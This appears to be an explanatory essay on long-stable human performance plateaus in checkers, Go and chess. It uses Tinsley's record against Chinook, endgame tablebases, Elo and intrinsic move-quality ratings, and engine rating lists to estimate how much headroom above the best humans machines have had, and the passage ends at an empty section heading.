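# What Long-Stable Human Performance Plateaus Reveal About AI Headroom

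## What a performance plateau is and how headroom is measured

A performance plateau is a period of decades in which the best human performance on a fixed measure hardly changes. Board games, sport and some branches of science all have them. They matter for forecasting artificial intelligence because computers have passed the best humans in several fields where the human record had long been flat. The margins ranged from small to enormous.

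Human records in checkers and Go looked much alike. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reports that Marion Tinsley, the strongest checkers player on record, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991; ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* gives seven losses in 45 years. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that the quality of Go professionals' moves stayed roughly constant from 1950 to 2016.

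Tinsley had been playing checkers almost as well as the game allows. The checkers team proved that the game is a draw when neither side errs, and they found only unimportant mistakes when they compared published human analysis with the proof's main lines. In Go, the quality of professionals' moves had been flat for 66 years, then rose steeply after AlphaGo beat a world champion in March 2016 and stronger programs followed, so the rules of the game were not what had held professionals at their old level.

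### Ceiling, headroom and gap

The ceiling of a task is the best performance possible on it. The rules of a game can set the ceiling, and so can noise or missing information. For example, a forecaster who knew everything knowable would still miss some events because outcomes are partly random. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling. The gap is how far machines exceed the best humans at a given date.

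Headroom is *c* − *h*, where *c* is the ceiling and *h* is the best human result on a scale where higher is better. The gap is *m* − *h*, where *m* is the best machine result on the same scale. No machine can pass the ceiling, so the measured gap is a lower bound on the headroom. A small gap may mean that there was little headroom, but it may also mean that the engineers have not finished improving the machine or that they stopped once it beat the best human.

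Checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, is unusual in having a proven ceiling. Chess has roughly the square of that number, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to stay unsolved for a long time. In chess, Go and most other pursuits, any figure for headroom is therefore an estimate that depends heavily on the method used.

The spread of ability among humans is also different from headroom. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that this spread is wide. Chess ratings, for example, run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion, and programs needed roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800. The page explicitly leaves aside how far performance could extend above the human level. A wide human range is compatible with a champion who is nearly perfect or one who is far from it.

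### Why a human record goes flat

Psychologists have argued about plateaus for more than a century, mostly in how individuals learn. Edward Thorndike complained in 1913 that training in schools and industry kept stopping at "spurious limits", levels that people could have passed. In *The Essence of Interaction in Boundedly Complex, Dynamic Task Environments*, Gray, Lindstedt and colleagues build on his work, using "plateau" for a limit that a new method can overcome and "asymptote" for a real limit. The distinction matters in practice because, as Gray's *Plateaus and Asymptotes* points out, plateaus and asymptotes are overcome by different means. Both look like a flat line on a chart, so it is safer to call the line a plateau first and then look for the cause.

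A plateau in human performance has four possible explanations. The best humans may be near the best possible performance. They may be limited by memory, speed and the amount of practice that fits into a lifetime. They may share conventions that nobody has reason to abandon. Or the measure may not be able to detect further improvement. More than one of these can apply at once, and probably often does.

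It is easiest to tell how close people are to the ceiling when someone can compute it, and hard otherwise. Frequent draws between champions are poor evidence, because two players with the same blind spots will also draw. Results against a stronger machine are better evidence. If the machine keeps gaining computing power and still cannot increase its margin over the best humans, they were probably close to the limit. Players that close can still be wrong. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes a checkers position that masters had believed for 97 years to be a win for White, until the program Chinook refuted them in less than a second.

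*Skills Plateau Because Of Decay And Interference*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, offers a plausible mechanism for limits of memory and practice. Suppose a doctor sees five diseases weekly, another five monthly and another five yearly. A doctor who forgets whatever she has not seen for a week ends up knowing five diseases, one who forgets after a month knows ten, and one who forgets after a year knows fifteen. Each reaches her level quickly, and thirty more years of practice do not raise it. Alexander also proposes interference, in which similar memories blur together. His evidence is uneven (part of it is an acquaintance's account of learning vocabulary from flashcards), and all of it concerns single careers. A field's record is the best performance across many careers, and books and databases pass knowledge from one career to the next. Personal forgetting can therefore flatten the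 record only where performers must rely on their own memory under time pressure.

This can be tested, because performance should then depend on time and tools, as it does in chess. Regan, Macieja and Haworth's *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* used a chess program to measure strong players' errors move by move. It found that errors rise sharply as players approach the standard time control at move 40, then drop back after move 41. Tetris has a simpler limit of the same kind. At level 29 a piece falls the height of the board in a third of a second, which is very hard for human eyes and fingers to keep up with. The programs that Gray and colleagues trained place each piece instantly and play no worse at level 12,000 than at level zero. Where limits like these fully explain a plateau, machines should have a good deal of headroom, and humans who study the machines should gain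 rather little, since their memory and reflexes have not changed.

Plateaus that come from shared conventions lead to the opposite expectation. The standard example is the high jump, where performance seemed to be topping out in the 1960s and the small gains came mainly from more people competing and training better. Then in 1968 Dick Fosbury won the Olympic title by going over the bar backwards, and in 1973 a jumper using his technique took the world record. The improvement came from the method, not from stronger legs. Methods persist partly because switching makes performance worse at first. Two-finger typists who try to learn touch typing get slower before they get faster, and many give up. Experts face this too, and a competitor who loses while trying an unfamiliar idea has a good reason to go back to the old one. Something similar happens in whole populations. *Innovation and cumulative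 culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* found that contestants settled on one general solution, improved it by small refinements, and only occasionally jumped to a dissimilar one.

The test for whether a plateau comes from convention is whether human performance rises soon after somebody demonstrates a better way, with no change in human brains or in the hours available. Go passes this test, and the recovery could even serve as a rough measure. The part of the gap with the machine that humans close by studying it was probably convention, and the rest has some other source. This evidence arrives only after the breakthrough, so it is not much help in forecasting one. Before 1968, high jumpers made a sequence of tiny gains within one technique, which is what an observer would have expected if they were near their physical limit. Gray and colleagues concede that the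 difference between convention and a real limit is often clear in hindsight.

The remaining possibility is that people did improve and the measure missed it. A test with a maximum score cannot register further improvement by anyone who has reached the maximum. A world ranking always has exactly one number one, so it cannot show whether today's top performer is better than earlier ones. The remedy is to rescore old performances on a measure that does not depend on the opponents. Chess ratings show why this is necessary.

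### The Elo scale

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the rating system that most competitive games now use in some version. The difference *D* between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score, which is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a difference of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, so the expected score is 1/1.562, or 0.64. For 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, which gives 0.76. For 700 points, 10^(−1.75) is 0.018, which gives 0.983. A score of 98 out of 100 might consist of 96 wins, four draws and no losses. FIDE (2023), the world chess federation, uses a printed table that is based on a slightly different curve and differs from the formula when the rating gap is large.

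| Rating difference | Expected score, formula | Expected score, FIDE table |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 0.947 | 0.96 |
| 700 | 0.983 | 0.99 |
| 1000 | 0.997 | 1.00 |

Large gaps are hard to measure directly, as the bottom rows show. The weaker side scores fewer than two points in a hundred games at a 700-point gap, and about a third of a point at a 1000-point gap. A short match cannot distinguish the two. Testers therefore rate the strong player through a chain of intermediate opponents, or have the stronger side concede odds (material in chess, stones in Go) until the games become even.

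An Elo rating measures a player's standing within a pool of players, so flat ratings at the top of the pool don't prove that skill has stayed flat. After each game, a player's rating changes by *K* × (actual score − expected score), where *K* is 10 for a chess player who has reached 2400. The formula doesn't include the quality of the moves. If every professional improved by the same amount over a decade, their results against each other would still match their expected scores, and their ratings would not change. FIDE itself calls the scale "an arbitrary one", and Regan and colleagues remark that adding 1000 to every rating in 1971, and to those of all later newcomers, would have left today's order of players unchanged.

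The rating scale itself can also drift. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, the statistician Jeff Sonas (2023) reported to FIDE that higher-rated players had for years scored well below what the table predicts, because ratings had become too spread out. He attributed this to a formula that set newcomers' first ratings too low, which drained points from established players. He estimated that the whole pool was short about 110 million points and that the shortage had almost certainly reached the top thousand players. A grandmaster whose rating stayed flat during those years may therefore well have been improving.

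### One gap, two sizes

An absolute measure scores the performance itself. Regan and Haworth's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* proposes rating chess players by the quality of their moves, as judged by a strong engine. The error in a move is the difference, in pawns, between the engine's evaluation of the position after its own preferred move and after the player's move. (Errors in lopsided positions are discounted, because strong players make larger ones there.) Averaged over many games, this error can be compared across periods, even for players who died before Elo ratings existed. By this measure, players with the same rating in the late 1970s, the early 1990s and the late 2000s made moves of about the same quality, so the Elo scale had held fairly steady up to then. The best players' moves, however, had been improving since the mid-1800s.

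The same difference in skill can look small on one measure and large on the other. In the figures that Regan and colleagues give, players rated 2700 lose an average of 0.0572 pawns per move and players rated 2200 lose 0.0883, a difference of about a thirtieth of a pawn. Yet by the Elo formula, a player rated 500 points higher is expected to score about 95 points in a hundred games. The small errors add up, and over forty moves the weaker player falls behind by about a pawn and a quarter. Each game is scored only as a win, a draw or a loss, so a narrow win counts as much as a lopsided one. Over many games, a small but steady advantage therefore earns the stronger player nearly all the points.

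Elo can also understate a difference in skill. In a game that is drawn with best play, two players whose errors are all too small to lose will draw every time, so their Elo difference will be zero even if one is ten times as accurate as the other. Results are the right measure for predicting who would win, but measuring how much decisions have improved requires looking at the moves. Confusing the two measures can easily make machine progress look much smaller or larger than it is.

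The move-quality scale also gives an estimate of the ceiling. Regan and colleagues fitted a straight line to their data, rating = 3571 − 15413 × (average error), so a player who made no errors would be rated 3571. As a rough check, they suppose that a player rated 2800 can draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and loses the rest, which is a score of 1 percent. The logistic Elo formula converts that score into a difference of 798 points, which puts perfect play just under 3600. FIDE's table converts it into 677 points, which would lower the ceiling to 3477, and nobody knows whether one draw in fifty is the right figure. A more serious weakness of the straight-line estimate is that errors were measured against the choices of Rybka 3, an engine far weaker than later programs, and any move better than Rybka's choice counts as an error. The figure of 3571 is therefore an estimate for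 a player whose moves Rybka 3 would never count as errors, and the true ceiling may be some way above it.

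## Checkers and chess endgames, where perfect play is known

Researchers have computed the result of perfect play in checkers and in every chess position with only a few pieces left. By then, experts had studied both for well over a century. The best checkers player turned out to be close to perfect, but some settled opinions about simple chess endings were wrong.

### Tinsley and Chinook

Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor in Florida, became world checkers champion in 1955. He lost only seven of the thousands of games he played in his last 45 years, according to Jonathan Schaeffer's *Marion Tinsley* (1996). Two of those losses were to Chinook, a program built by a team Schaeffer led. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) also gives seven losses, but starting from 1948, and Deseret News' *Champion vs Machine in Checkers* gives nine in 36 years. Schaeffer's count implies five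 losses by 1991, while *Checkers Is Solved* gives three. The disagreement hardly matters, since even nine losses in two thousand games would be fewer than one in two hundred.

A record like this can overstate a player's accuracy. Schaeffer reports that most of Tinsley's opponents played for a draw, and that Tinsley once gave up the game for twelve years for lack of competition. Opponents who are not trying to win seldom punish mistakes. Chinook took risks against him, so their games are a better test of how much he got wrong.

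Tinsley and Chinook played 67 games between 1990 and 1994, in two US championships, an exhibition match and two title matches. Tinsley won five, Chinook won two, and 60 were draws. Both of Chinook's wins came in the London title match of August 1992, which Tinsley won by four games to two with 33 draws, according to the University of Alberta's *1992 Man vs. Machine World Championship*. The Spectator (1992) called Chinook's first win the first by a program against a human world champion in an official title match in any mental sport, and traced it to a weak tenth move by Tinsley. Three of Chinook's four losses in that match came from mistakes in the opening, and the fourth was a forfeit in a drawn position.

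For the 1994 rematch in Boston, Chinook had twice as many processors, each five times as fast, and twelve times as much opening knowledge. The first six games were draws, though in the second Tinsley made an early mistake and had to find the only move that did not lose. He then withdrew because of illness, and the title passed to Chinook without a decisive game. Doctors diagnosed cancer a few days after he withdrew, and he died in April 1995.

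The extra computing power had not produced a clear margin, as one would expect if Tinsley was near the limit. Six games are a small sample, but Chinook's developers had also found that searching deeper no longer improved its play much. Don Lafferty, Tinsley's protégé, replaced him in Boston and tied a 20-game match with one win each and 18 draws, according to the University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship*. He lost a second match in 1995 by a single game, with 31 draws.

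Other champions did worse than Tinsley against Chinook. Derek Oldbury, who held the official title after Tinsley resigned it, lost three games to Chinook and drew nine. In all three losses, Chinook had evaluated the positions as draws but chose moves that made the draw hard to find, and Oldbury eventually made a mistake. Ron King, another leading grandmaster, had lost seven games to Chinook, drawn nine and won none. Tinsley therefore largely set the human plateau at the top of checkers, and there was more headroom above the players just below him.

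### How the proof works

These matches could not show how far Tinsley was from perfect play, because Chinook made mistakes too. The 2007 proof provided the standard of perfect play that the matches lacked. A game is weakly solved when researchers know the result of perfect play from the starting position and a strategy that achieves it, and strongly solved when they know the result from every possible position. Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers, using two searches that met in the middle.

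One search ran backwards from the end of the game. The program listed every position with one piece, then every position with two, and so on. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. The remaining positions are draws. The team classified all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces this way and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes. The databases for up to eight pieces took seven years to compute, from 1989 to 1996. When the team restarted the project in 2001, the same computation took a month.

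The other search ran forwards from the start of the game. A managing program stored the growing tree of moves and picked positions whose values would advance the proof. It sent each one to a solver, which first ran Chinook for about 15 seconds and, if that did not settle the result, spent about 100 seconds on a search designed to prove results. At first the manager treated any position that Chinook evaluated above a chosen threshold as won. It completed the proof on that assumption, then raised the threshold and repeated the proof until only real wins counted. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so pieces disappear quickly and most lines soon reach positions in the databases.

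The forward search needed only about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in every five million. To show that Black can draw, the program has to find just one adequate move for Black at each turn, but it must do so for every move White could make. It then does the same for White. In each proof, it can skip the other moves available to the side trying to draw.

Grandmasters had believed for decades that checkers was a draw. Their published analysis was good enough that the Chinook team used its "best" line of play to guide the early stages of the search. But when Chinook checked a large book of opening moves, drawn mostly from published sources, it corrected several hundred positions. In most of them, human analysts had missed a move that saved the draw.

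By a rough calculation, Tinsley's results leave little headroom. A perfect opponent who beat him in the two games he lost to Chinook and drew the other 65 would have scored 34.5 points out of 67, or 51.5 percent, a lead of about 10 Elo points. Chinook probably failed to exploit some of his mistakes. If it missed four out of every five losing mistakes, a perfect opponent would have won ten games and led by about 50 points. Estimates of the same gap for chess champions run to several hundred points. Two losses are too few for a more precise figure, and the proof covers the standard starting position, whereas tournament players draw one of 144 openings by lot. Some of those openings leave one side in difficulty from the third move, so even a strong player cannot count on an easy draw.

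### Queen against rook

A tablebase is the chess equivalent of the checkers databases. It gives the result under perfect play for every position with a particular set of pieces, and usually the number of moves needed to win. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories began building tablebases in the mid-1970s for his chess machine Belle.

*How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) explains how a computer solves king and queen against king and rook. The computer generates all 1.9 million legal positions and marks every checkmate with a zero. It then takes back one move from each checkmate and marks the resulting positions with a one, since the side to move can mate at once. Positions in which every legal move leads to a one get a two. This continues until no new position can be marked. About nine in ten positions receive a number. The highest is 61 half-moves, so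 the side with the queen never needs more than 31 moves to win. The unnumbered positions are draws, many of them because the rook can capture the queen immediately.

When Friedel and Thompson invited strong players at a tournament in New Jersey to win the ending against Belle, the players said it was easy and then failed repeatedly. The best-known attempts were by Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion, who played two exhibition games against Belle in 1978. He started the first from one of the two positions that require the full 31 moves. The rules allow a draw if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, and after 45 moves Browne conceded that he could not win in time. He studied the ending and tried again from a different position, and Rubery, in *Mark Rubery Chess*, notes that he won the rook on move 50, the last move available. DavidMMIX, in *Browne v Belle*,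 attributes the win to a manoeuvre repeated over the final 16 moves, in which Black would have been safe if he could have passed but had to make a move that worsened his position.

Browne's headroom depends on whether it is measured by score or by number of moves. He finished half a point short of the maximum score in the first game and reached it in the second, though a perfect player would have needed at most 31 moves. Two games are little evidence about grandmasters in general, but Friedel adds that the world champions Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov also failed in a hurried attempt at a tournament in Brussels. In 1895, Edward Freeborough had edited a 130-page book on this one ending, so some knowledge of it was already available.

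### Two bishops against a knight

Theory had the right verdict on queen against rook, even though players lacked the technique, but it was wrong about two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position with the knight next to its king near a corner. They judged that the bishops could not break it, though they thought the bishops won in most other cases. Every later authority agreed, according to EG's *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), the first report of the computer's result.

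John Roycroft, editor of the chess endings magazine EG, had come close to refuting the verdict. He showed in 1972 that the bishops can force the king out of its corner, but not whether the defender could set up the same defence in another corner. It looked to him as if the defender could. When Thompson asked him in 1983 which five-piece ending to compute, Roycroft chose this one without hesitation.

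Thompson's database showed that the bishops win from the Kling and Horwitz position and, apart from a few quick draws, from every other position. The longest win took 66 moves, with nothing captured before the knight. After the bishops drive the defending king out of the corner, it repeatedly seems about to reach safety elsewhere. Stopping it takes about 23 moves that appeared in no book and that EG said were played at times with "excruciating slowness and mystery". Another dozen moves win the knight.

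Human theory was wrong about the Kling and Horwitz position even under the fifty-move rule. A win that needs 66 moves is a draw in a tournament, but in Thompson's longest line the defender reaches that position after about 21 moves, which leaves about 45. A player with the bishops who started from there could have won within the rules.

### Why the two cases differ

Humans came much closer to perfection in checkers than in queen against rook, even though checkers has more than 10¹⁴ times as many positions. The number of positions therefore does not explain the difference. A large number makes a game hard to solve by exhaustive computation, but people do not play that way.

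Branching, the number of legal moves at each turn, probably matters somewhat. A checkers player has roughly eight legal moves when no capture is available, and often only one when a capture is. On an open chessboard, a queen can have 27 moves and its king another eight, so a human can follow a line further in checkers. But the branching in queen against rook stays the same as a player learns the endgame, so it can't explain the player's improvement. At fourteen, the Hungarian player Peter Leko failed against the computer at Friedel's house, worked out a method in his head overnight, and won without an error at breakfast.

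The length of the winning line is a more serious obstacle, although Tinsley could cope with very long ones. In a 1990 game, he told Schaeffer that Chinook would regret its tenth move. Chinook searched twenty moves ahead and evaluated its own position as better, but it would have had to search sixty moves ahead, probably counting each side's turns separately, to see that the move lost. Schaeffer attributes Tinsley's judgement to experience, as he had studied thousands of related positions and did not need to calculate every line.

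Experience like that requires reliable feedback, which checkers provided far better than the chess endings did. Checkers players used the same openings again and again, the losers looked for their mistakes, and the improvements went into a literature that had been growing for 125 years. Queen against rook is rare, and Rubery points out that it looks easy in tournaments because the defender usually does not know how to resist. Attackers who beat poor defenders wrongly conclude that the ending is simple. The books called the Kling and Horwitz position a draw, so players who believed them had no reason to spend forty moves trying to win it, and the error was unlikely to be found in play. Belle and its successors were the first opponents to defend perfectly every time, and Browne and Leko both improved quickly once they had one to practise against.

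Checkers supports this explanation, because its endings exposed the same weakness. Researchers have found a ten-piece position that takes 279 half-moves to win. In the 1995 match, Lafferty deliberately entered an ending he thought he could draw, but Chinook's databases showed it was lost. Even Tinsley was still trying to win a game at the 1994 US championship when officials consulted the databases and found the position was a draw. He was strongest in the openings and middle positions he had met many times, and those decided most games.

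The two kinds of evidence are therefore not quite comparable. Tinsley's record averages over whole games, most of which never reached an obscure ending, while the tablebase tests gave grandmasters positions chosen because they were difficult. A chess champion could misplay queen against rook for a whole career with little effect on his rating. That also helps to explain why the weakness persisted after tablebases became available. In 2001 Peter Svidler had a queen against Boris Gelfand's rook and could have won in 13 moves, but he did not find the method and the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule.

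## Chess

Tablebases cover only positions with a few pieces, so researchers have had to estimate how close grandmasters came to perfect play over whole games of chess. Those estimates have risen as engines improved. The moves of top players have also improved more steadily than the slow rise in their ratings suggests.

### How flat the human record was

Bobby Fischer was rated 2785 when he won the world title in 1972. Garry Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851 in 1999 and Magnus Carlsen's at 2882 in 2014, so the record rose by 97 points in 42 years. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak would have scored about 64 points in 100 games against the Fischer of 1972, provided the rating scale had not drifted.

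Fischer is a misleading starting point, though, because he was so far ahead of everyone else. Boris Spassky, the champion he beat, was rated 2660. In 1981 the top of the list was about 2700, and Regan and colleagues counted forty-five players at or above that level thirty years later. They did not think rating inflation caused the increase, because the number of players rated above 2200 had grown along a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve biologists use for animal populations with limited resources. Such growth accounts for the extra masters without any drift in the scale.

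Intrinsic ratings avoid drift because they score moves rather than results. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) compares the method to "solitaire chess", a magazine puzzle in which readers guess a master's moves and earn points for each choice. Scoring moves also provides a larger sample, since a professional may play only 50 games in a year but make about 30 real decisions in each, or about 1,500 in total.

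The method starts with an engine that scores every reasonable move in each position. The model then assumes that a player chooses the best move with some probability *p*₀, and a worse move with probability

*p* = *p*₀^*a*, where *a* = e^((*δ*/*s*)^*c*)

Here *δ* is how much worse the move is, in pawns, with a discount when one side is already well ahead. (The compendium has a minus sign in the exponent, which would make bad moves more likely than good ones.) A small *s* means the player notices small differences in value, and a large *c* means the player rarely makes big mistakes. The move probabilities must add to one, which determines *p*₀. Regan fits *s* and *c* to a player's games and uses them to project the player's average error on a fixed set of positions. The straight line described earlier converts that error to a rating.

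The fitted values are *s* = 0.078 and *c* = 0.502 for players rated 2700, and *s* = 0.123 and *c* = 0.490 for players rated 2200. If a level position has only two sensible moves and one is half a pawn worse than the other, the 2700 player in the model chooses the worse move 17 percent of the time and the 2200 player 22 percent.

Regan's values for single world championship matches jump about. The 1927 match between Alexander Alekhine and José Raúl Capablanca comes out at 2770, the 1951 match between Mikhail Botvinnik and David Bronstein at 2555, and the 1984 match between Karpov and Kasparov at 2810. Read singly, they would suggest that top players got much worse for a quarter of a century. Simple averages over longer periods are steadier:

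| Title matches | Number | Average intrinsic rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1858–1896 | 11 | 2234 |
| 1907–1937 | 11 | 2568 |
| 1951–1969 | 9 | 2644 |
| 1972–1995 | 11 | 2717 |
| 2000–2010 | 5 | 2798 |

By this measure, the quality of title matches rose by about 150 points between the 1950s and 1960s and the 2000s. The comparison is rough, partly because Regan had revised his procedure for the 1951–1969 matches but not yet for the others. The values also depend on the kind of chess the players chose. Games 10 to 29 of the 1984 match, nineteen draws and one win, score 3002, while the first nine games score 2588. Quiet games offer fewer chances to go wrong, and the model does not credit players for setting their opponents difficult problems. Fischer's value for the 1972 match is only 2650, with a range from 2434 to 2867, although his 1971 matches average 2921.

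*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) also found improvement, in a much larger sample. It compared 11.6 million moves with the choices of the engine Stockfish 16. Half came from the twenty highest-rated players, the twenty best juniors and the twenty best players over 65 in each year from 1985 to 2021, and the rest from their opponents. The top twenty improved steadily, without the jumps the researchers had expected when strong engines and the internet reached home computers in the late 1990s and when neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s. Only the juniors jumped, in the late 1990s. An earlier study of world champions by Strittmatter and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Bilalić and colleagues, also found steady improvement, but with a marked acceleration in the mid to late 1990s.

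Chess players therefore improved slowly during what the ratings suggested was a plateau. Regan and colleagues attribute the improvement to better health and to wealth that lets more people take up the game. They also discuss the objection that Karpov's generation would have played 50 to 100 points better with modern databases, and reply that they are measuring moves, whatever their source. The objection still matters for headroom because it implies that some of the old champions' shortfall was missing knowledge that later players could look up. The youngest grandmasters benefited most, and the age record for the title fell from 15 years and 4 months in 1991 to 12 years and 7 months by 2002.

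Shared convention seems to explain little of the remaining gap between top players and engines. If grandmasters had been playing far below their ability because nobody had shown them better moves, their play should have improved sharply once engines showed them, as it did among Go professionals. But neural-network engines had no significant effect on elite chess play by 2021. By then, top players had studied with stronger engines for about fifteen years and were still far behind them, so limits of memory and calculation are the more likely cause.

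### Forecasts from the depth of search

A classical chess engine generates its possible moves, then the opponent's replies, and so on to some depth, measured in half-moves (one move by one side). It scores the final positions and works backwards to find the move that leaves it best off if both sides choose well. A typical position has about 38 legal moves, so searching one half-move deeper would multiply the work by about 38. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice, reduces that factor to about six.

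Search depth depends on computing speed, which was rising predictably, so programmers could forecast playing strength if they knew how much each extra half-move of search added. Ken Thompson tested this in the late 1970s by playing his machine Belle against copies of itself that searched to different depths, in 20-game matches. The version searching three half-moves scored 4 points against the version searching four, a difference of about 240 Elo points. The version searching four scored 5.5 against the version searching five, a difference of about 170. When he extended the series to nine half-moves, the gains shrank at ratings above about 2000, though twenty games per match are too few to measure the gains precisely. Thompson later recalled that doubling the speed added about 100 points in that era and that he had expected world-class play at 12 or 13 half-moves.

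*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) projected computer chess ratings by assuming that they would keep rising in a straight line with search depth. Programmers had found that each extra half-move added about 200 points. The team had built Deep Thought as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1988 it beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, ten months after Kasparov had answered "No way" when asked whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. Deep Thought had a US rating of 2552 and searched 750,000 positions per second. Its successor, which three of the team were designing at IBM, was to search about a billion.

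Their forecast was a rating of 3400, about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above Kasparov's record. If each extra half-move requires searching six times as many positions, a 1,000-fold speed-up adds log 1000 / log 6, or about 3.9 half-moves. At 200 points each, that is 770 points, which would raise a machine rated 2552 to about 3320. They seem to have started instead from the machine's recent results, which were above 2600. Going from 750,000 positions per second to a billion is also a 1,333-fold speed-up, which adds almost exactly 800 points. A lead of 500 over Kasparov puts him at 2900, though his international rating in 1990 was 2800. The American scale probably ran higher.

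Kasparov accepted that such a machine might beat ordinary grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!" He expected the best players to prepare for a computer's particular weaknesses. Its developers thought the machine might win as soon as 1992. In 1997 Deep Blue, which came out of the IBM project, beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match.

The straight-line rule predicted that Deep Blue would beat Kasparov by much more than one point. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions per second, 267 times as many as Deep Thought. By the rule, that speedup adds 3.1 half-moves of depth and about 620 points, for a rating of about 3220. Deep Blue's 58 percent score implies a rating of about 2960, if Kasparov is taken as 2900 on the same scale. Six games leave a wide margin of error, but the shortfall is consistent with the flattening Thompson had seen. Later engines show the same pattern over a wider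 range. Houdini 3, a leading program of 2013, gained about 300 points from doubling the positions searched at 2,000 positions per move, but about 80 points at two million.

Engines on ordinary computers passed the best humans soon afterwards, in the mid-2000s according to Bilalić and colleagues. Engine strength then stagnated for a few years before rising again. The 1990 forecast of a 3400 rating by Hsu and colleagues, which extrapolated speed alone, was too high for Deep Blue but too low for what engines eventually reached. Much of the later progress came from better software, including neural networks that evaluate positions.

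This kind of forecast also doesn't account for a ceiling on playing strength. It predicts a machine's strength from the number of positions it searches, so it would have predicted ever-higher ratings even in a game that humans already played almost perfectly. Thompson's experiments could at least have detected a nearby ceiling, since the program's gains would have shrunk to nothing as it approached the limit.

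### Estimates of perfect play

Regan's first estimate, described earlier, put the ceiling just under 3600. It assumes that a 2800 player can draw one game in fifty against any opponent, and it depends heavily on that fraction. One draw in ten games would put the ceiling at about 3310, and one in two hundred at about 3840.

An engine makes a better reference player than a human because it is closer to perfect, so estimating the rating of perfect play takes less guesswork. Regan's *Truth From Zero* (2017) postulated that the best programs of the day, with a little randomness in their choices, would score at least 10 to 15 percent against any strategy. The randomness matters because an opponent who knew exactly how a program would reply could prepare one winning game and keep repeating it. TCEC, a championship for engines, rated Stockfish 8 at 3226, so a score of 10 to 15 percent puts the ceiling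 between about 3530 and 3610. Regan added that a program scoring over 90 percent against a randomised Stockfish 8 would refute his postulate. By 2020 the developers of Stockfish put version 11 about 150 points above the version that had lost to DeepMind's program AlphaZero in 2017, which corresponds to a score of 70 percent.

Regan's more recent version of the argument uses a stricter definition. *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), his notes from a University at Buffalo seminar on chess and computation, calls a strategy "top-class" if it is expected to score at least 25 percent against every possible opponent. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 25 percent is 191 points weaker than the opponent. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be more than about 200 points above it, which Regan takes to mean a maximum in the 3800s. He considers this plausible for an engine with generous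 thinking time, though nobody has proved it, and proposes 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play.

The measurements of human moves in the same notes add little evidence about the ceiling. Regan plotted ratings against average error and extended the line to zero error. For games from the second half of 2024, the line reaches zero at 3193, which can't be the ceiling because existing engines are rated higher. Extending the share of moves that match the engine's first choice to 100 percent gives a rating above 5000, but this figure is no more reliable, since leading engines agree on the best move only about 75 percent of the time at the depths he uses. Regan attributes the problem to the analysis, which runs at a strength of about 3100 to 3200. He warns that his data lose resolution above 3100, so any higher figure needs other evidence.

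That warning also applies to the fitted line's 3571, so its agreement with the draw argument confirms little. Regan's upper estimate has risen from just under 3600 to about 4000 in thirteen years, as the best engines have become stronger. Someone using this kind of estimate in 2005 would have been right that chess champions had several hundred points of headroom, but could not have said whether it was closer to 600 or 1,000.

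### Engine ratings in 2026

Engines are still improving. Stockfish's developers report that version 19, released in September 2026, gains up to 44 points over version 18 in direct tests. Its lead over humans is harder to measure because testers disagree on its rating. The testing group CEGT rated version 18 at 3612 on a single processor (Schüle, 2026, *CEGT*). Another group, CCRL, gives the same version two very different ratings (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). A third tester, Pohl (2026), rates it at 3875.

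| Source | Kind of games | Rating of Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Schüle | Standard chess, one processor | 3612 |
| Banks | Chess324 (shuffled starting positions) | 3829 |
| Pohl | Openings chosen to reduce draws | 3875 |
| Banks | Fischer Random chess (shuffled starting positions) | 4093 |

The gap to Carlsen's peak of 2882 is 730 points on the first list and 1,211 on the last. An Elo rating only describes results within a pool of players, and humans no longer play in the engines' pools, so none of these figures is wrong. Each tester fixes the scale at a convenient point. Pohl sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he considers "realistic" human ratings for engines impossible. Time limits and hardware also differ between lists.

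The choice of openings matters most at this level because strong engines tend to draw from balanced positions. Testers who want to tell them apart start games from positions where one side already has an advantage. In 27,000 of Pohl's games, White won 9,835, Black won 40 and the other 17,125 were draws. A 40-point difference between two versions on his list therefore mostly reflects how often each wins with White's advantage or avoids losing against it. The same two versions might be almost level in games from the usual starting position.

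Bilalić and colleagues nevertheless compare the scales directly, setting Carlsen's rating of 2851 against 3550 for Stockfish 16, and conclude that he would need about a thousand games to win one. By the Elo formula, a player rated 700 points lower would score about 17 points in a thousand games, so Carlsen would need more than thirty draws as well as the win. Nobody has played such a match, and how often a human would draw across that rating gap is a guess. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish estimated that version 11, on a four-core processor, could give the human champion a thousand times its own thinking time and still break even.

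### Games at odds

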